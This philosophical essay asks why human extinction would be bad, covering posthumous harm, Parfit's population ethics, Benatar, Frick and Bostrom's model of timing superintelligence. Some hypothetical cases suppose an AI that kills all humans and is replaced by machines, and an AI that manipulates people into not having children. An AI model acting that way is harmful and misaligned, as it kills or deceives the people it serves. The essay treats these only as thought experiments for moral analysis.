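On hedonism, Ines loses 40 in both cases, just as Paula does. On the other two theories, she loses more if the asteroid kills her than if lightning does, because the asteroid takes away both the rest of her life and the success of what she had already done.

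The 6 is invented, but we can test whether it is plausible. It implies that, for her own sake, Ines should prefer dying at 40 with the cure to follow over dying at 45 with no cure, since 46 is more than 45. She may well prefer this, but perhaps for the patients' sake, just as a parent might give up a year of life for a child. If she thought only of herself, she might want the five years, and then we should use a smaller number. We should also allow for the chance of failure, since most research fails. If the cure had only a 1 in 10 chance of working, she would lose 0.6 on average instead of 6.

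The extra loss doesn't require an extinction either. If a fire destroyed the laboratory and all its records the day after Ines died, she would lose the same 46. If she were the only person who understood the method, her death by lightning alone would end the project. Extinction differs in that it ends almost all such projects at once, including those that many people are ready to take over.

Paula may be somewhat affected. If James is right that even a good meal gets some of its value from its place in a continuing human history, then Paula's dinners were worth less than she thought. Alice's sculpture suggests otherwise. But Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that we have reason to care about humanity's fate because of our attachment to it, not our contribution. Someone can love a football club without ever playing for it. If Paula loves humanity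 in this way, its end might be bad for her on a broad enough desire theory, even though she has done nothing for later generations.

### When would the harm happen?

Epicurus's puzzle about timing comes up again here, because Ines no longer exists when the cure fails to arrive.

The philosopher George Pitcher argued in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that events after a person's death can harm her. We can think of a dead person as the living person she was or as the corpse she is now. Nothing can harm the corpse, but Pitcher thought that later events can harm the living person. He argued that this doesn't require the future to change the past, because later events can make something true of an earlier time without causing anything to happen then. If someone had blown up the world while Ronald Reagan's successor was in office, it would have been true during Reagan's own presidency that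 he was the second-to-last president. Nobody could have known this at the time, and it would not have affected what Reagan did.

Similarly, if an asteroid is going to destroy the earth, it is already true while Ines is working that nobody will ever use her results. On Pitcher's view, the asteroid makes it true that she was spending her life on something that would fail, but it doesn't act backward in time to harm her. So she was harmed during the years she pursued the cure, even though she was happy then and everything seemed to be going well.

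We can't tell how well Ines's life is going until long after it is over. This may seem odd, but we already accept something similar about living people. If an athlete trains all winter for a race and the organisers cancel it in the spring, we can say that she was training for a race that was never going to take place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls it more promising to place the harm within the victim's lifetime than at the time of the later event.

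Another objection doesn't depend on timing. If you wanted to drive trains when you were six but have since given up that ambition, it is no loss to you now that you don't drive them. According to the Encyclopedia, Parfit holds that satisfying a desire we no longer have does nothing for our well-being. Once Ines is dead, all her desires are past desires, so it seems that nothing can frustrate her.

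One reply is that losing a desire by changing your mind is different from losing it by dying. The child who wanted to drive trains changed his mind and no longer wants the job. Ines wanted the cure for as long as she wanted anything, and her desire didn't depend on being alive to see it. If she had lost interest at 39, it would be much less plausible that the failure of the cure was bad for her. This seems enough to distinguish the two cases, though someone who thinks that only present desires count won't accept it. An achievement theorist can avoid the objection, because that theory is concerned with what Ines accomplished, not what she wants now.

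A follower of Epicurus would reject all of this. Even on the views most favourable to posthumous harm, it usually adds little to Ines's loss of 40 years of life.

### Do we owe it to the dead to carry on?

People who died long before the asteroid also had hopes for later generations. Philosophers have given several arguments that extinction would let those people down.

According to the unfinished-business argument, humanity has begun projects that no single generation can complete, such as understanding the universe or establishing lasting peace, and it would be bad to stop halfway. If this is bad because humanity as a whole fails to achieve something, it isn't a loss to Mara herself. It is a loss to her only if she took part in these projects or cared about the result, and then she is in much the same position as Ines. The argument also requires us to decide which projects were worth completing.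 People have worked for generations to conquer their neighbours or to keep others in slavery, and nobody should regret that they didn't finish. Some worthwhile projects, such as fully understanding the universe, may have no end.

Kaczmarek and Beard (2020), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, are concerned with wrongs rather than losses. They argue that even if everyone alive freely agreed to bring about human extinction, it would wrong our forebears, who gave up their lives, health and livelihoods for the good of posterity. Extinction would make these sacrifices less worthwhile.

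This argument is more persuasive about some sacrifices than others. A nurse who died fighting an epidemic in 1918 saved people who went on to live good lives, and extinction in our century wouldn't undo any of that. Someone who buried seeds for people to plant in 500 years would have a better complaint. It is also unclear how much we owe people for benefits we never asked for. If your grandfather worked himself to death so the family could keep its shop, you may owe him gratitude, but perhaps you don't have to run the shop.

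Kaczmarek and Beard's argument doesn't imply that Asteroid is worse for Mara than Lightning, because an asteroid can't betray anybody. But the argument could apply to War. If Mara had made sacrifices all her life so that later generations could have clean rivers, the people who started the war would wrong her by killing her, and perhaps also by making her sacrifices pointless. They could wrong her in the second way even if she had already died of something else.

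The philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about the threat of nuclear war, thought that extinction would make the dead suffer a "second death". In his view, people who have died live on in the memories of others, and if nobody were left to remember them, it would be as if they had never existed.

Extinction can't literally erase a life that has already been lived. If Mara lived for 40 years and taught Leo to swim, nothing that happens later can change that. The evidence of her life can disappear, but that happens to almost everyone anyway. Hardly any of us can name all eight of our great-grandparents, let alone their parents. If being forgotten is a second death, most people who have ever lived have already suffered it, and extinction adds little except for the recently dead and the famous.

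Scheffler offers a more modest account of why we want people to remember us. Having friends and relatives who will outlive us lets us think of the future as "like a party one had to leave early" rather than a gathering of strangers. This comforts people, but only while they are alive. Mara had this comfort until noon in all six cases, though in the four in which everyone dies, her belief that friends and relatives would outlive her was false.

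### Who has most reason to delay extinction?

Handfield thinks our most powerful reason to prolong the existence of our species is that extinction would frustrate people's projects. He sets aside the pain of a catastrophe, because we have just as much reason to protect people from pain in a famine or war that the species survives. Since humanity can't last forever, he compares an earlier extinction with a later one.

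This makes the reason depend on when people live. Ines's work comes to nothing if humanity ends next year, but if it ends in 5,000 years, she has had about as much success as she could want. Extinction next year would threaten Plato's projects less, because people have already studied his work for over two thousand years. Handfield therefore calls the main reasons to delay extinction partial. They come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations, and people who lived much earlier have these reasons to a lesser extent.

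The philosopher James Lenman pointed out that some generation has to be the last, so delaying extinction only passes the misfortune on to later people. From an impersonal standpoint, it isn't obvious why it should matter who suffers it. Handfield replies that the earlier and later generations are not in the same position. Suppose humanity can end in 2100 or 2300. If it ends in 2100, people alive then are worse off than they would have been with successors. If it ends in 2300, the last people also see their projects fail, but they would never have existed if humanity had ended in 2100, so the delay has not made them worse off. We therefore have a reason to delay extinction for the sake of actual people, and no reason of that kind against delaying it.

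The same argument could be made again in 2300 and at any time after that. It would support having another generation even if life were getting steadily worse. Handfield thinks the longer humanity lasts, the more likely it becomes that ending it would be better on impartial grounds. The last generations could then face a tragic conflict between what they owe each other and what would be best overall.

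Handfield notes that an impartial observer with any benevolence would also want people's projects to succeed. Calling the reasons partial means that Ines, her colleagues and the people who love them have the most at stake in her cure, not that only she should care about it.

### Would a machine civilisation carry on what Mara cared about?

In Successor, an AI kills everyone and a worthwhile machine civilisation follows. Scheffler briefly considers a similar case, in which human beings disappear and a new species of nonhuman persons appears on earth. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what the new species was like and how its history related to ours. But he doubts that most of us would find it as good as the survival of human beings, partly because we would not feel at home in the new species' future.

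Whether any of Mara's aims survive depends on what they are. Suppose the machines in Successor keep our records and take an interest in them.

| What Mara wants | Lightning | Empty takeover | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo to grow up | Yes | No | No |
| A cure for a human disease | Yes, if others finish it | No | No, as there are no patients |
| Others to build on her theorem | Yes, if it interests them | No | Yes, if it interests the machines |
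| Her language to survive | Yes, if people speak it | No | Perhaps, if the machines use it |

If Mara is like Ines, the machines can do almost nothing for her. They might work out the cure in an afternoon, but she wanted to help people who were ill. If she is a mathematician, Successor could be nearly as good for her projects as Lightning, and better than a human future in which everyone loses interest in mathematics. If she is like Paula, what comes afterwards makes little difference to her.

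But people sometimes care who continues their work. A composer who hopes that others will play her music may not want it played by the army that murdered her family. Mara might feel the same about an AI that killed her son and then proved further results from her theorem. If she wanted to contribute to a shared human enterprise, the AI's use of her work may not fulfill that desire. It would be different if she had seen AIs as our successors and hoped they would outlive us, as some people do. Even then, she would presumably have wanted Leo to live to old age first.

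## Do the people who would never be born make the deaths worse?

Ines hoped to cure people who did not exist yet. If an asteroid kills everyone, neither those patients nor anyone else who would have been born later will ever exist. Some philosophers think this is by far the worst thing about extinction. Others think it is no loss, because nobody exists to miss out.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

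- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills everyone

Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was very much greater than the gap between peace and the 99% war, but he expected most people to say the opposite. Schubert and colleagues later found that most people do give this kind of answer when the smaller catastrophe kills 80%. Parfit's reason was that the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, whereas human history would end if the last 1% died too. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so what people have done so far could be a tiny fraction of human history.

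Parfit thought people could agree with him for different reasons. Utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. Others care little about the sum of happiness but would regret the end of science, art and moral progress.

### Comparing the sizes of the losses

Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive and that each would lose 40 good years, as Mara does. If everyone died, the victims would lose

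8.2 × 10⁹ × 40 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹¹ life-years

In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people might still be born. He assumed that humanity would last another ten million years, with a constant population and an average lifespan of 100 years. If all those lives were good, they would contain 5 × 10¹⁴ × 100 = 5 × 10¹⁶ good years, about 150,000 times as many as the victims would lose.

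Here are Parfit's two gaps in life-years, assuming that the survivors of the 99% war rebuild quickly:

| Gap | Lost by the people who die | Missing from the future |
|---|---|---|
| Between peace and the 99% war | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | Very few |
| Between the 99% war and the 100% war | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

If we count only what the victims lose, the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is 99 times as large as the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. If we also count the future people in Sagan's estimate, the second difference is over 150,000 times as large as the first.

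Parfit's conclusion would hold even if Sagan's estimate were far too high. The gaps would be equal if the missing future contained only 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years, which is what 8.2 billion people live through in 39 years. If Sagan's future had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, and there would otherwise be no future at all, the expected loss would be 5 × 10¹¹ life-years, still more than the victims of the 99% war would lose.

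But this way of counting can also make eight billion deaths a minor part of what is bad about the 99% war. Suppose the survivors take 1,000 years to rebuild, the population is close to zero in the meantime, and humanity ends on the same date as it would have anyway. With Sagan's steady population of about five billion, the delay would mean about 5 × 10¹² fewer life-years, fifteen times as many as the people killed in the war would lose. This conclusion is hard to believe, and whether we should believe it depends on whether a year that nobody is born to live counts as much as a year taken from Mara.

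### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

On the total view, the people who would never be born count as much as the people who die, because an extra good year is worth the same whether it goes to an existing person or a new one.

The best-known objection to the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A population of 10 billion people who each have 80 good years has a total of 8 × 10¹¹ good years. A population of 100 trillion people whose lives are only just worth living, each worth a hundredth of a good year in total, has a larger total of 10¹². On the total view, the second population is therefore better, although nobody in it has much to live for. However good the lives in the first population are, the second would still be better on this view if it were large enough.

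One way to avoid this is to count a new life as an improvement only if it is well above the point at which life is worth living. Suppose we subtract 10 from the value of every new life. Adding the 100 trillion people then makes the outcome much worse. But adding ten people with short lives worth 5 each also makes it worse, since 10 × (5 − 10) = −50. Adding one person whose life is pure agony, worth −30, changes the total by only −30 − 10 = −40. On this view, creating the person in agony is better than creating the ten people whose lives are worth living. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) mentions such "sadistic conclusions" as a strong reason to reject views of this kind.

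The repugnant conclusion is a serious problem for the total view, but less of one for Parfit's claim about extinction. It involves giving up very good lives for a larger number of lives barely worth living. Preventing extinction doesn't require that trade, at least if future people would live about as well as we do. Someone could reject the total view and still think a long, good future is worth much more than none. They would have less reason to trust the figure of 5 × 10¹⁶, since extra lives might add less and less value as the population grows.

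### Person-affecting views and the non-identity problem

On a person-affecting view, the 3.3 × 10¹¹ life-years that the victims lose still count if everyone dies, but the 5 × 10¹⁶ life-years of people who would never be born don't count, because no one is worse off without them.

This fits how we usually think about saving lives. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, discuss an example from John Broome. When a safer road saves someone's life, that person may go on to have descendants. Their combined well-being will usually be far greater than the survivor's, but nobody includes it when deciding whether to build the road. Similarly, in Lightning, if Mara would have had a daughter at 41, and the daughter would have had 80 good years, then on the total view the lightning prevented at least 120 good years. Most of us would count only the 40 that Mara lost.

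Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that we leave out the descendants because we know so little about how their lives would go, not because their lives have no value. They point out that we do consider future people when we can predict how we will affect them, for instance when deciding whether to fund research on inherited disabilities. That is true, but many people would leave out Mara's unborn daughter even if they were certain she would have been happy.

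Person-affecting views face a different difficulty, the non-identity problem. Suppose a country can either conserve its groundwater or use it up over the next century. The choice affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later would have been a different child, so after 200 years there may be nobody who would have existed under both policies. The people alive then will have lives worth 80 if the country conserves the water, whereas an equal number of different people will have lives worth 50 if it uses the water up.

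Using up the water seems clearly worse than conserving it. But it isn't worse for the people with lives worth 50, since they would never have existed if the country had conserved it. Nor is it worse for the people who would have had lives worth 80, since they never exist. So on a strict person-affecting view, effects on the distant future give us no reason to conserve the water.

In a paper published after his death, Parfit proposed a wide person-affecting principle, on which one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have. If having a good life benefits the person who lives it, conserving the groundwater gives people larger benefits, even though they are different people, so the principle gives the right answer in that case. But extinction would give no benefits to the people in Sagan's future, so the principle also implies that extinction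 is in one way worse than a future in which they exist.

If we applied the wide principle only when the same number of people will exist whatever we do, we could object to using up the water and remain neutral about extinction. But it is hard to see why a good life should count as a benefit only when it replaces another life.

### Does it matter how humanity goes extinct?

Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, which happens to people, from being extinct, which is the state of the world afterwards. On equivalence views, only the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct are bad, while on further-loss views, being extinct is bad too.

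Torres asks us to imagine a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. On both kinds of view, it gets worse as the death toll rises. When the last person dies, an equivalence theorist thinks it stops getting worse, whereas a further-loss theorist thinks it suddenly becomes worse still. Parfit thought this jump was enormous, but another further-loss theorist could think it was quite small.

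The two views differ most when nobody dies early. Suppose an AI gives people such good arguments against having children that everyone freely decides not to have any, and humanity dies out over the next 120 years. If nobody suffers as a result, an equivalence theorist has nothing to object to. But the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Whether the AI persuades people or manipulates them matters, because an extinction that people were tricked into would not be voluntary.

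Suppose instead that the AI kills everyone instantly and painlessly, as in Empty takeover. An equivalence theorist must then decide whether death is bad for the person who dies. A follower of Epicurus would say nothing bad has happened. On the deprivation account, this is the worst possible disaster, because no other could kill more of the people alive at the time. Torres accepts a qualified equivalence view and thinks these deaths would give us very strong reasons to prevent such an extinction.

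Torres's distinction differs slightly from the one between person-affecting and impersonal views. If an asteroid prevents Ines's cure, the absence of later generations may be bad for *her*, because 15 years of her work come to nothing. This is an additional loss in Torres's sense, since it is neither suffering nor an early death. But a person-affecting theorist can accept it, because it is a loss to someone who existed. If Scheffler is right that we need successors in order to value much of what we do, humanity's absence can also matter without unborn people losing anything.

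### Benatar on killing and dying out

Some philosophers think it would be better if there were no more people. David Benatar argues from an asymmetry between pain and pleasure that coming into existence is always a harm. If a person exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, the absence of her pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of her pleasure is not bad, because it deprives nobody. On this view, never existing has an advantage and no disadvantage.

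The obvious objection to Benatar's asymmetry is that if the absence of pleasure isn't bad when nobody is deprived of it, it is unclear why the absence of pain should be good when nobody is relieved. Benatar thinks the asymmetry best explains why it would be wrong to have a child who would live in agony, but not wrong to decline to have a happy one. A simpler explanation is that a child in agony would have a complaint against us, whereas a happy child who was never born would not exist to make one.

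Benatar's view does not imply that we should welcome the asteroid. He distinguishes a dying-extinction, in which people stop having children and the last generation lives out its life, from a killing-extinction. He thinks only a dying-extinction could be acceptable. It may be bad for Mara that she was born, but she already exists and has an interest in staying alive. Killing her would frustrate that interest, and she would gain nothing from the empty world that followed.

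So Parfit and Benatar can agree that Mara's death is bad for her and still disagree about the absence of later generations. Parfit thinks this absence makes Asteroid far worse than the deaths alone would, while Benatar thinks it is the only way in which Asteroid is an improvement.

### Could people who never exist object?

We have mostly been asking how good or bad an outcome would be. Perhaps people who never exist also have a claim on us to create them, in which case causing extinction could wrong them. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

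- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people to suffer pain or death.
- It would involve various psychological traumas.

Finneron-Burns is a contractualist, so like Scanlon she asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed extinction. A person must object on their own behalf, not just because the world would contain less of something valuable. She therefore thinks a contractualist may appeal only to pain and death and to psychological trauma. The loss of civilisation is not in itself bad for any particular person. And if we follow a principle that lets us not create someone, that person never exists to bear a burden. She thinks it would not be wrong for humanity to die out if this harmed no one alive against their will.

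Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we should consider failures to benefit people as well as burdens. Following Parfit, they argue that existing can be *good for* a person without being *better for* her than never existing. It would be better for her only if never existing would have been worse for her, and it is hard to see how it could be. But if she exists and is glad to be alive, her life is good for her. They think that when we choose an outcome in which she doesn't exist, we ignore reasons that she would have in the outcome where she does.

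Finneron-Burns also argues that existence can't be an interest, because we must exist before we can have interests. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that what matters is the kind of life a person would have. We would presumably wrong someone by creating her if her life were bound to be terrible, so the way we bring people into existence can affect their interests. But this comparison doesn't settle the dispute, because the person with the terrible life exists and can complain, which is what Finneron-Burns requires.

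She also worries that if possible people could object to our not creating them, almost everything we did would be wrong. If you spend this evening reading, you may prevent the existence of a child you would otherwise have conceived. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that claims to be created need not be as strong as the claims of people who already exist, so we could recognise such claims and still usually give priority to actual people.

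They concede that none of this would force a contractualist to change her mind. Their argument works better as a defence of one possible version of contractualism than as an objection to Finneron-Burns's version.

It is also unclear how much the claims of unborn people would add if an extinction involved killing. Contractualists usually compare individual objections rather than adding them up. Mara can already reject any principle that permits people to kill her to end humanity. If 500 trillion possible people also object, but each has a weaker objection than hers, the case against the principle is no stronger. Their claims would make the most difference in a voluntary extinction, where nobody alive would have a strong complaint.

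### Humanity as something valuable in itself

The philosopher Johann Frick agrees with Finneron-Burns that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy, but he thinks humanity itself has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He compares it to great works of art, cultures and the wonders of nature. If we appreciate such things properly, we will want them to survive. On this view, extinction is a further loss beyond the deaths, even though no one loses the chance to be born.

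On Frick's view, the loss of humanity doesn't grow with the number of people who would have lived. If humanity is like a cathedral, an asteroid destroys one irreplaceable thing, whether it would have lasted another thousand years or another ten million. The victims therefore don't look insignificant beside 500 trillion possible people, but we need some other way to decide how bad the loss is.

Fanciullo calls theories like Frick's "additional value views" and contrasts them with the view that the future is only as good as the lives in it. Frick does not think humanity should survive however bad life becomes. Fanciullo asks how bad life would have to be before extinction was better, and he thinks we can't find an answer.

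To illustrate Fanciullo's argument, suppose 1,000 more people will exist, and each of their lives will be either just worth living (+1) or just not worth living (−1). If all 1,000 lives are worth living, it seems better for humanity to survive. If none are, he expects Frick to agree that extinction would be better. So if we replace good lives with bad ones, one at a time, survival must at some point stop being better.

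With 500 good lives and 500 bad ones, total well-being is 0. If one more good life turns bad, the total falls to −2. Fanciullo thinks that if survival is then no better than extinction, humanity's final value hardly matters, because it made a difference only when the total was exactly 0. If survival is still better, Frick has to say how many more good lives could turn bad before it stops being better, and any number seems arbitrary.

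Frick could answer that the comparison is imprecise. Parfit's example is whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Perhaps neither was greater, but they weren't exactly equal either, because one more paper by Einstein would not have settled the matter. Similarly, a future with slightly more bad lives than good ones might be neither better nor worse than extinction. Fanciullo replies that this only moves the difficulty, since there must still be a first point at which the future becomes worse than extinction.

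But the lack of an exact figure may not be much of a problem. If humanity's final value were equal to 100 of these lives, survival would stop being better at 450 good lives and 550 bad ones. We have no idea whether 100 is the right number, but we have the same trouble with other things valuable for their own sake. Nobody can say exactly how much traffic congestion would justify demolishing a medieval cathedral, but that doesn't mean the cathedral is worth only the pleasure people get from it.

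We could also make humanity's value conditional on total well-being not being negative. *Human extinction and conditional value* contrasts these "conditional value views" with "outright value views". If humanity's value is 100 and total well-being is 0, changing one life from +1 to −1 would reduce the value of the future from 100 to −2. Fanciullo is right that it is odd for such a small change in one life to make so large a difference.

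However, a value that rarely changes whether survival is better can still affect how much better it is. With 505 good lives and 495 bad ones, the future is worth 10 if we count only well-being, but 110 if humanity has a final value of 100. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that even if we are confident that humanity's survival is good, the weight we should give to reducing extinction risk may depend on how good it is.

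### Is any of this part of Mara's loss?

Suppose the total view is right and the absence of the people who will never be born is a loss of 5 × 10¹⁶ life-years. This loss doesn't make Mara's death worse for her. Without the asteroid, she would have died at 80 whether humanity lasted another 200 years or another ten million. She loses 40 years in either case, even though the asteroid prevents vastly more lives in the second.

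It would also be a mistake to divide the lost future among the 8.2 billion victims, which would give each a share of about 6 million life-years. In Parfit's 99% war, over eight billion people die, but humanity still has a future. Mara could be one of the dead and lose just as much as if everyone had died. Humanity's future depends on whether enough people survive, not on whether she in particular does.

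Humanity's survival might sometimes depend on whether we rescue Mara. Estimates of how many people humanity would need to recover range from about 150 to 40,000. Suppose the true number is 150, and there are 149 people in a bunker while Mara is outside. If we let her in, humanity survives. The total view then gives us an overwhelming reason to rescue her, much stronger than if the bunker already held 1,000 people. But she has no more to lose by staying outside than she would in that case. We would have the same sort of reason to rescue a surgeon who could go on to save 20 patients before someone who couldn't. The patients' lives would make it more important to save the surgeon without making the surgeon's death worse for the surgeon.

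The wide person-affecting principle leads to the same result. If the people who are never born miss out on a benefit, that benefit would have been theirs, not Mara's. If Frick is right, humanity loses its place in the world, but that loss isn't hers either. Even if the absence of future people makes her work pointless, as it does for Ines, she does not herself lose the 5 × 10¹⁶ good years that are missing from the world.

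### If machines take our place

In Successor, human beings die out but the future is not empty. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett uses cases like this to question a common argument for delaying advanced AI, which holds that extinction would destroy almost all future value, so even a slight reduction in the risk justifies a long delay. Barnett thinks this is a good argument about asteroids, because a large enough asteroid would leave no civilisation behind. But if AIs killed us, they might build a flourishing civilisation of their own. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to all sentient beings should then count the AIs' well-being as well as ours. Barnett suspects that people who ignore the AIs' well-being do so because they are attached to the human species for its own sake.

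We can compare four of Mara's cases in life-years if we use Sagan's estimate of the future and assume that the machine civilisation in Successor would be exactly as good as the human one it replaces.

| Case | Mara's loss | Loss to everyone who dies | Value missing from the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | 40 | 40 | Little or none |
| Asteroid | 40 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Empty takeover | 40 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
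| Successor | 40 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 0 |

If the machine civilisation were only a tenth as good as ours, the missing value in Successor would be 4.5 × 10¹⁶. If it were twice as good, the future would be better by 5 × 10¹⁶ than if humanity had survived. On the total view, that gain would far outweigh the victims' losses, so the takeover would be an improvement overall. Many people will see this as another reason to reject the total view. The separateness of persons is relevant here because the machines' good lives would not compensate Mara for the 40 years they took from her.

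Barnett compares the takeover to each human generation replacing the last. But parents usually die after having had most of the life they could expect, and their children don't kill them. In Successor, the machines kill 8.2 billion people, many of them children. Barnett accepts that human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, even if the AIs that replaced them mattered just as much. His comparison is more plausible if we consider only who inhabits the world afterwards.

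Critics have objected that the AIs might not be conscious, or might not care about the things that make our lives worthwhile. Barnett replies that their civilisation could be better or worse than ours, and that we should suspend judgment because we have so little evidence. But great uncertainty doesn't imply that the expected loss is zero. If there is a 50% chance that the machines' future would be worthless and a 50% chance that it would be as good as ours, the expected loss is 2.5 × 10¹⁶ life-years. The expected loss would be zero if the better of these two futures were twice as good as ours, but we would need some reason to think that the good possibilities balance the bad ones in this way.

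On Frick's view, the machines' happiness isn't enough to make up for the loss of humanity. If a museum burns down and somebody builds an equally good one, we can still regret losing the paintings that were in the first. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues that what we mean by "humanity" often depends on what we value about human beings. If we value reason and moral choice, the machines in Successor might preserve what we value, but if we value human families, languages and ways of life, they would probably preserve very little of it.

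If only people now alive matter, the last column of the table is irrelevant, and Successor is just as bad as Asteroid, however well the machines live afterwards. Nick Bostrom adopts this standpoint in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence.

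## Can a risk of extinction be traded against deaths from ageing?

If the cause of a death makes no difference to how bad it is for the person who dies, then a death from AI and a death from ageing differ only in how much good life the person loses, and we can weigh one against the other. An AI that might kill everyone might also cure ageing, so perhaps people now alive should want someone to build it, even if the risk is high.

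The blogger Nicholas Decker reaches this conclusion in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that we are all going to die anyway, and that the only plausible way to prevent this is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work people can do. He writes that extinction is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen".

Like murder, extinction would not add to the number of deaths among people now alive, since each of them will die exactly once anyway. But if an AI kills Mara at 40, she loses 40 years of life. One reader of Decker's post replied that if we only care about people alive now, shuffling their deaths is "a really big deal".

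Decker worries less about timing because his view of death is close to Epicurus's. He thinks we fear death while we are alive, but that being dead does not matter to us at all. This makes both extinction and death from ageing look less bad. If Mara loses nothing by being dead, it is unclear why she should risk anything to avoid dying at 80. Decker could answer that the wishes of living people are what count, and he believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. We would still need to know how much risk they would accept.

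### Bostrom's gamble

Bostrom (2026) tries to work out this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky heart surgery, because the patient may die in surgery but will die soon without it.

In his simplest model, we either launch superintelligence now or never do. Launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. If nobody launches it, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07%. People would then live for about 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 more years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if

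(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

so x must be below about 97%. A launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would still pass, because a 10% chance of 1,400 years is worth 140 years on average.

The result is less extreme if success adds fewer years of life. If people would have 60 years left instead of 1,400, the condition is (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x must be below about 33%.

Bostrom's general formula also allows for changes in how good life is:

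x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the annual risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life after the launch is twice as good, one limit rises from 97% to 98.6% and the other from 33% to 67%.

Nothing in the formula depends on what kills people if the launch fails. It does depend on how long they would otherwise have lived, so it gives different answers for different people. Here are the limits for Mara, her son Leo and the man of 80 with eight good years left:

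| Person | Years left without AI | Highest acceptable risk for 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk for 20 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, 10 | 70 | 95% | 22% |
| Mara, 40 | 40 | 97% | 33% |
| Man of 80 | 8 | 99% | 71% |

The formula also assumes that superintelligence is the only way to get the extra years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that ordinary medical research will give Mara 1,400 years anyway. Her expected future without AI is then 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 1 − 176/1400 ≈ 87%. A commenter on LessWrong, where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, complained that Bostrom never estimates this chance. Bostrom does model a world in which death rates fall before the launch, and he agreed in the discussion that progress in anti-ageing medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

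### How long to wait

We could also launch superintelligence later, when it is safer. But people will die while they wait. Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and calculates how many more years people can expect if the launch happens after t years:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is their chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years they would then have. p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The best time to launch is

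t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this is zero or less. Some of Bostrom's results are:

| Annual fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

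If safety research achieves very little, people gain little by waiting, and if it goes very fast, they needn't wait long. The longest waits come when the risk is high and falls slowly. (The paper's own table gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. A commenter noticed that the formula gives about 31.4.)

### Discounting, long lives and the worse off

Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. This is what happens to the best waiting time if the risk falls by 10% a year:

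| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is also twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year also adds less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes a large difference because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, they are worth only about 33 years, and the 40 years without AI are worth about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44% in a choice between launching now and never launching. But discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

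Extra years may also be worth less to people who already have many. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or have twice as long left to live. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, on which the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Without discounting, this reduces the limit from 97% to only 93%.

Others think it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live longer. If they are right, and Mara would reach 80 anyway, she should accept almost no risk to live longer. Bostrom suspects that this view is attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they clearly valued further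 life.

Bostrom thinks that giving priority to people who are worse off usually favours launching sooner, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and many of them can't wait. This depends on who counts as worse off, though. If the worse off are those who have lived the fewest years so far, we should give priority to the young, who have more time to wait.

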